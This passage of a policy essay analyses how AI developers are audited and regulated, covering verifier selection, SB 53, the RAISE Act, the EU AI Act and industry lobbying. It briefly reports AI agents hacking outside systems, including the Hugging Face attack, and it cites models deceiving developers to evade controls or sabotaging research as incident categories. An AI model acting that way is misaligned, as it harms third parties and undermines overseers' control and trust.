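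Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Honest reports could change the plants' behaviour because the regulator could fine or close those with very high emissions. An honest report on an AI developer would have less effect if no authority could act on it.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or rechecks. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A second technician can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model would deceive its overseers. This makes rechecks harder and an evaluator's bias more difficult to detect.

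Anthropic does not pay METR a fee for its work, so the arrangement avoids one fault of the old Gujarat system. The other main faults remain, because Anthropic chose METR and no independent body repeats a sample of METR's work.

### Independent verification organisations

Several American proposals would make it law that developers choose their own auditors. The state would set a level of safety and license private independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify that developers meet it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a version by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers work more closely with the technology than any agency does and can update their standards faster.

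Connecticut has gone furthest. A law it enacted in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability. A California bill that offered stronger legal protection failed this session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers.

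The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, has republished AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier known to be strict could therefore lose business to a more lenient one.

Gujarat's experience strongly supports the objection. Its auditors also worked under a state scheme and competed for customers, and neither feature kept their reports honest. Competition may have made the reports less honest, because a plant could switch to an auditor who reported what it wanted.

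Letting developers choose their verifier can do harm even if every verifier is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five verifiers use different methods and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the state assigns one at random, the chance of a wrong clearance is 20%. If the developer can work out in advance which methods its model would pass, the chance rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), because only one of the five has to be wrong.

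Connecticut could keep its verifiers but change how companies get them. The department could assign one of the five by lot, collect a standard fee from developers, pay the verifiers from that fund and have another organisation repeat some of the tests. According to EconoTimes, however, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has noted that evaluators' methods are inconsistent and that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. The state could also give verifiers a model with a known flaw and check which of them find it. If certification is voluntary, developers that dislike random assignment could choose not to seek a certificate, so it would have to be valuable enough in court to persuade them to take part.

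The essay republished by LawAI favors mandatory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimates a danger eventually loses its own money. This gives insurers a reason to be strict even if developers look for the cheapest one. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer already uses INPO's grades to set premiums. Insurance works less well for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly about. Insurers have little past data for pricing them, and an insurer whose policy covers up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion.

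## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks, and how industry shapes them

Outside evaluators can publish a bad finding, but they cannot fine a developer. California can do so under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The act requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and lets the state penalise departures from it.

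### What SB 53 requires

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies most of its duties to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping human control.

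The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The act sets no threshold or safeguard of its own. A company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so it could probably comply by saying that it seldom uses outside assessors. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail".

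The other main duties are these:

- Publication. When a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.
- Reporting. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are confidential. From 2027 the public gets an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.
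- Honesty. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
- Penalties. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the protections. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees can report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but the act does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, as OpenAI's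 employees did. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

### How a company could comply by weakening its text

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will spend eight weeks attacking the safeguards of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The framework bars the developer from releasing the model until the laboratory has finished. On March 1, the developer finds that a new model has this capability. A rival is about to launch a similar model, and each week of delay would cost the developer $10 million in profit.

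If the company releases the model on March 10 without the test, it breaks its framework and therefore the law. Waiting would have cost $80 million, and the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so the attorney general could allege several, but it would take 80, each fined the maximum, to match the cost of waiting.

The company can also avoid the violation by changing the promise on March 9 to "we use outside testing where appropriate" and releasing the model the next day. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, so readers may not see the change until April 8, four weeks after the launch.

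Several things limit this manoeuvre. The company must disclose at launch that no outsider tested the model, which would alert anyone who remembered the old promise. Its justification must not be misleading, so it could face a penalty for citing new science if its emails showed that it was worried about the rival. Its framework must still address outside assessment. Customers, journalists and its own staff may also object. But an honest justification such as "our competitors would not wait" would satisfy the act and would not need any public body's approval.

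Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that a company has little excuse for failing to meet the law's requirements, which he described as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). But letting companies choose their own plans also gives them a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break.

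### A legal document beside the voluntary one

Some developers have separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law. The legal document can also cover more than the voluntary one in some areas. Anthropic's compliance framework covers hacking, for which the current Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold.

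With two documents, a company can make ambitious promises in the voluntary one without worrying that California will fine it for missing them. That may keep voluntary policies more ambitious, but it also leaves fewer promises that the state can enforce. No court has decided whether separating the documents protects a company from fines. The voluntary policies also seem to fit SB 53's definition of a framework: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to statements in either document.

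### What California has enforced

The first public test of SB 53 was the dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required more safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied but admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, on which its reading of the framework depended. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The act's good-faith exemption covers statements but not failures to comply, so a developer that sincerely misreads its framework could still violate the act. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the act.

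The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap, because it did not trigger the law's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

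California then turned to older laws. In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He sued the company on November 16. The title page of his complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

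The suit is still pending, so it shows only that California is willing to act. But the laws behind it have an advantage over SB 53 because they cover deceptive or dangerous conduct regardless of what a company's framework requires. A company therefore cannot weaken them by rewriting its framework.

### Europe's separate duty to reduce risk

The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties that developers cannot change. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, set criteria for acceptable risk, and send the framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the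 chapter on safety and security.

European developers therefore still write their own frameworks, but the Commission can decide that one is inadequate. In the worked case above, it could ask whether the model was safe without the outside test, not only whether the company had followed the current text of its framework. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the Commission has been able since August 2 of that year to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million.

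The Commission has not yet announced a fine under these powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission will probably disagree, since its guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. If the lawyers are right, European law has much the same gap as SB 53.

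### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies much of SB 53, including the requirement that developers follow the frameworks they write, but it is stricter in a few places. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to explain "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Developers must also get the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for reporting on internal risks, whereas in California they can choose their own schedule.

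New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules (Wiley, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, large developers will pay assessments that fund the oversight. If the office can hire people who understand the frameworks, it could become a better-informed regulator than California's attorney general, whose staff cover every kind of business.

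The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's framework allowed it. The final version dropped the ban and does not require outside audits. Illinois has since passed a law built on similar ideas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

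### Seventeen experts on industry influence

The retreat from stricter drafts could be a sign of regulatory capture. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues studied that danger in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Wei and colleagues counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

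| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar attempts to persuade | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials can learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
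| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

These numbers show which channels experts think of, not how often companies use those channels or succeed with them. Seventeen people are also too few for the ranking to mean much. The table is more useful as a list of channels to check.

### Expertise and lobbying

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

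Laws can also closely resemble industry's proposals. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would require developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their tests, and ban them from lying about compliance. SB 53 includes all of these provisions. But an expert group appointed by California's governor had already recommended transparency and whistleblower protection in June, so the resemblance does not prove that Anthropic shaped the bill. A clearer case of a company drafting law is OpenAI's Californian ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, which it filed in December 2025 and merged a month later with a rival measure from the advocacy group Common Sense Media. That measure was unrelated to frontier safety frameworks.

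The evidence on lobbying is stronger. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry. According to the California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An earlier draft also required annual independent audits from 2030, which the enacted law does not. New York's fines fell by the same proportion, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

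This still does not prove capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. California's governor had vetoed a tougher AI bill in 2024, so SB 53's supporters had reason to accept a weaker one. A state that wants to keep an important industry might also choose low fines without anyone diverting it from the public interest. But almost every known change to the penalties, audits and protections favoured the developers, which is hard to explain by technical corrections alone.

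AI companies do not lobby as a bloc. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Rivalry between developers may limit regulatory capture by the industry as a whole, though each company can still push for rules that suit it.

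### Moves between policy bodies and developers

Job moves can influence policy in subtler ways, because officials and researchers who hope to work for a developer may avoid offending it, even if nobody asks them to. The Carnegie report is unusually open about job moves and discloses that six of its 18 writers and advisers changed jobs after doing the work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also co-led the expert group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who developed a version of the proposal for licensed private verifiers, is at OpenAI. Two others went to Coefficient Giving, the funder that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Another works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

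None of this shows that the report is biased. It favours stronger evaluation and better incident reporting, which would not obviously help a developer avoid scrutiny. Michael Chen, one of the writers, moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports. If states could not hire from this small community, they would have even less expertise. The larger worry is that so few experts are financially independent of the companies. An official who wants a second opinion may find that most of the people qualified to give one work for a developer or receive money connected to one, or did in the past.

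### When OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21, 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. This contradicts a simple account of capture, in which companies always want weaker rules.

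Stigler's theory could explain part of OpenAI's reported request. OpenAI had already begun spending heavily on monitoring, and a legal duty would make its rivals do the same. It also proposed a narrow definition of incidents, limited to "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. That definition might not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research. The reported request did not include higher fines or mandatory audits, and it came ten days before California's legislature was due to stop passing bills for the year. Even so, the change would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed, and it would bind OpenAI in the part of its work that outsiders see least. Lawmakers could accept the proposal but define incidents more broadly.

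### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

Lawfare's proposal to copy the regulation of American brokers would put an industry body, supervised by a public agency, between developers and the state. In principle, this has a large advantage over SB 53, because a developer could no longer lower a standard by editing its own framework. Congress could also protect the body from antitrust claims.

The model depends on features that the developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI lacks. Membership would have to be compulsory, or a company could leave when the rules became burdensome. The authority would need the power to fine members and delay releases. Above all, the agency supervising it would need enough technical staff to repeat some tests itself. Otherwise the agency would have to rely on the authority's own account of whether it had done its job, which is the problem supervision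 is meant to solve. Even FINRA, which has compulsory membership and a strong supervisor, has let many brokers with misconduct records stay in the industry.

If DeMarzo and colleagues are right that an industry body enforces just enough to keep the government out, its strictness would depend largely on the strength of its government supervisor. Congress would then have to build most of a capable regulator before it could safely delegate to the industry body.

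### The federal bills

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Arrangement | Can a public body block a model? | Where the expertise would be |
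|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not under the act | Mostly in the companies |
| RAISE Act | Not under the act | A new state office, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by restricting its sale | The AI Office and a panel of independent scientists |
| Supervised industry body | Only if Congress gives its supervisor that power | Mostly in the industry body |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | A new federal regulator and private verifiers |
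| MONITOR Act | Yes, by refusing approval before release | A new federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a backstop regulator but set no binding federal safety standards, even in its revised form. The regulator could stop a dangerous model, but without such standards it would have less basis for acting against a developer that had merely been careless. The July version also relied on verifiers that developers hire.

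Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. If the evidence were unclear, the model would stay off the market until the regulator was satisfied, whereas SB 53 requires the state to prove a violation afterwards. But a regulator without its own testers would have to rely on the developer's evidence, and a check made only before release would have missed the Hugging Face attack.

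The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a backstop regulator with independent expertise. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, as embedded evaluators from METR and Apollo do now, but they would answer to the government, so a developer could not send them away. The bill would also make developers liable to third parties for harm from their models' unintended actions. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

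Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in the next one. A new regulator would also need to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers. A federal agency on ordinary government pay could not match AI developers' salaries, whereas INPO could match those in the nuclear industry.
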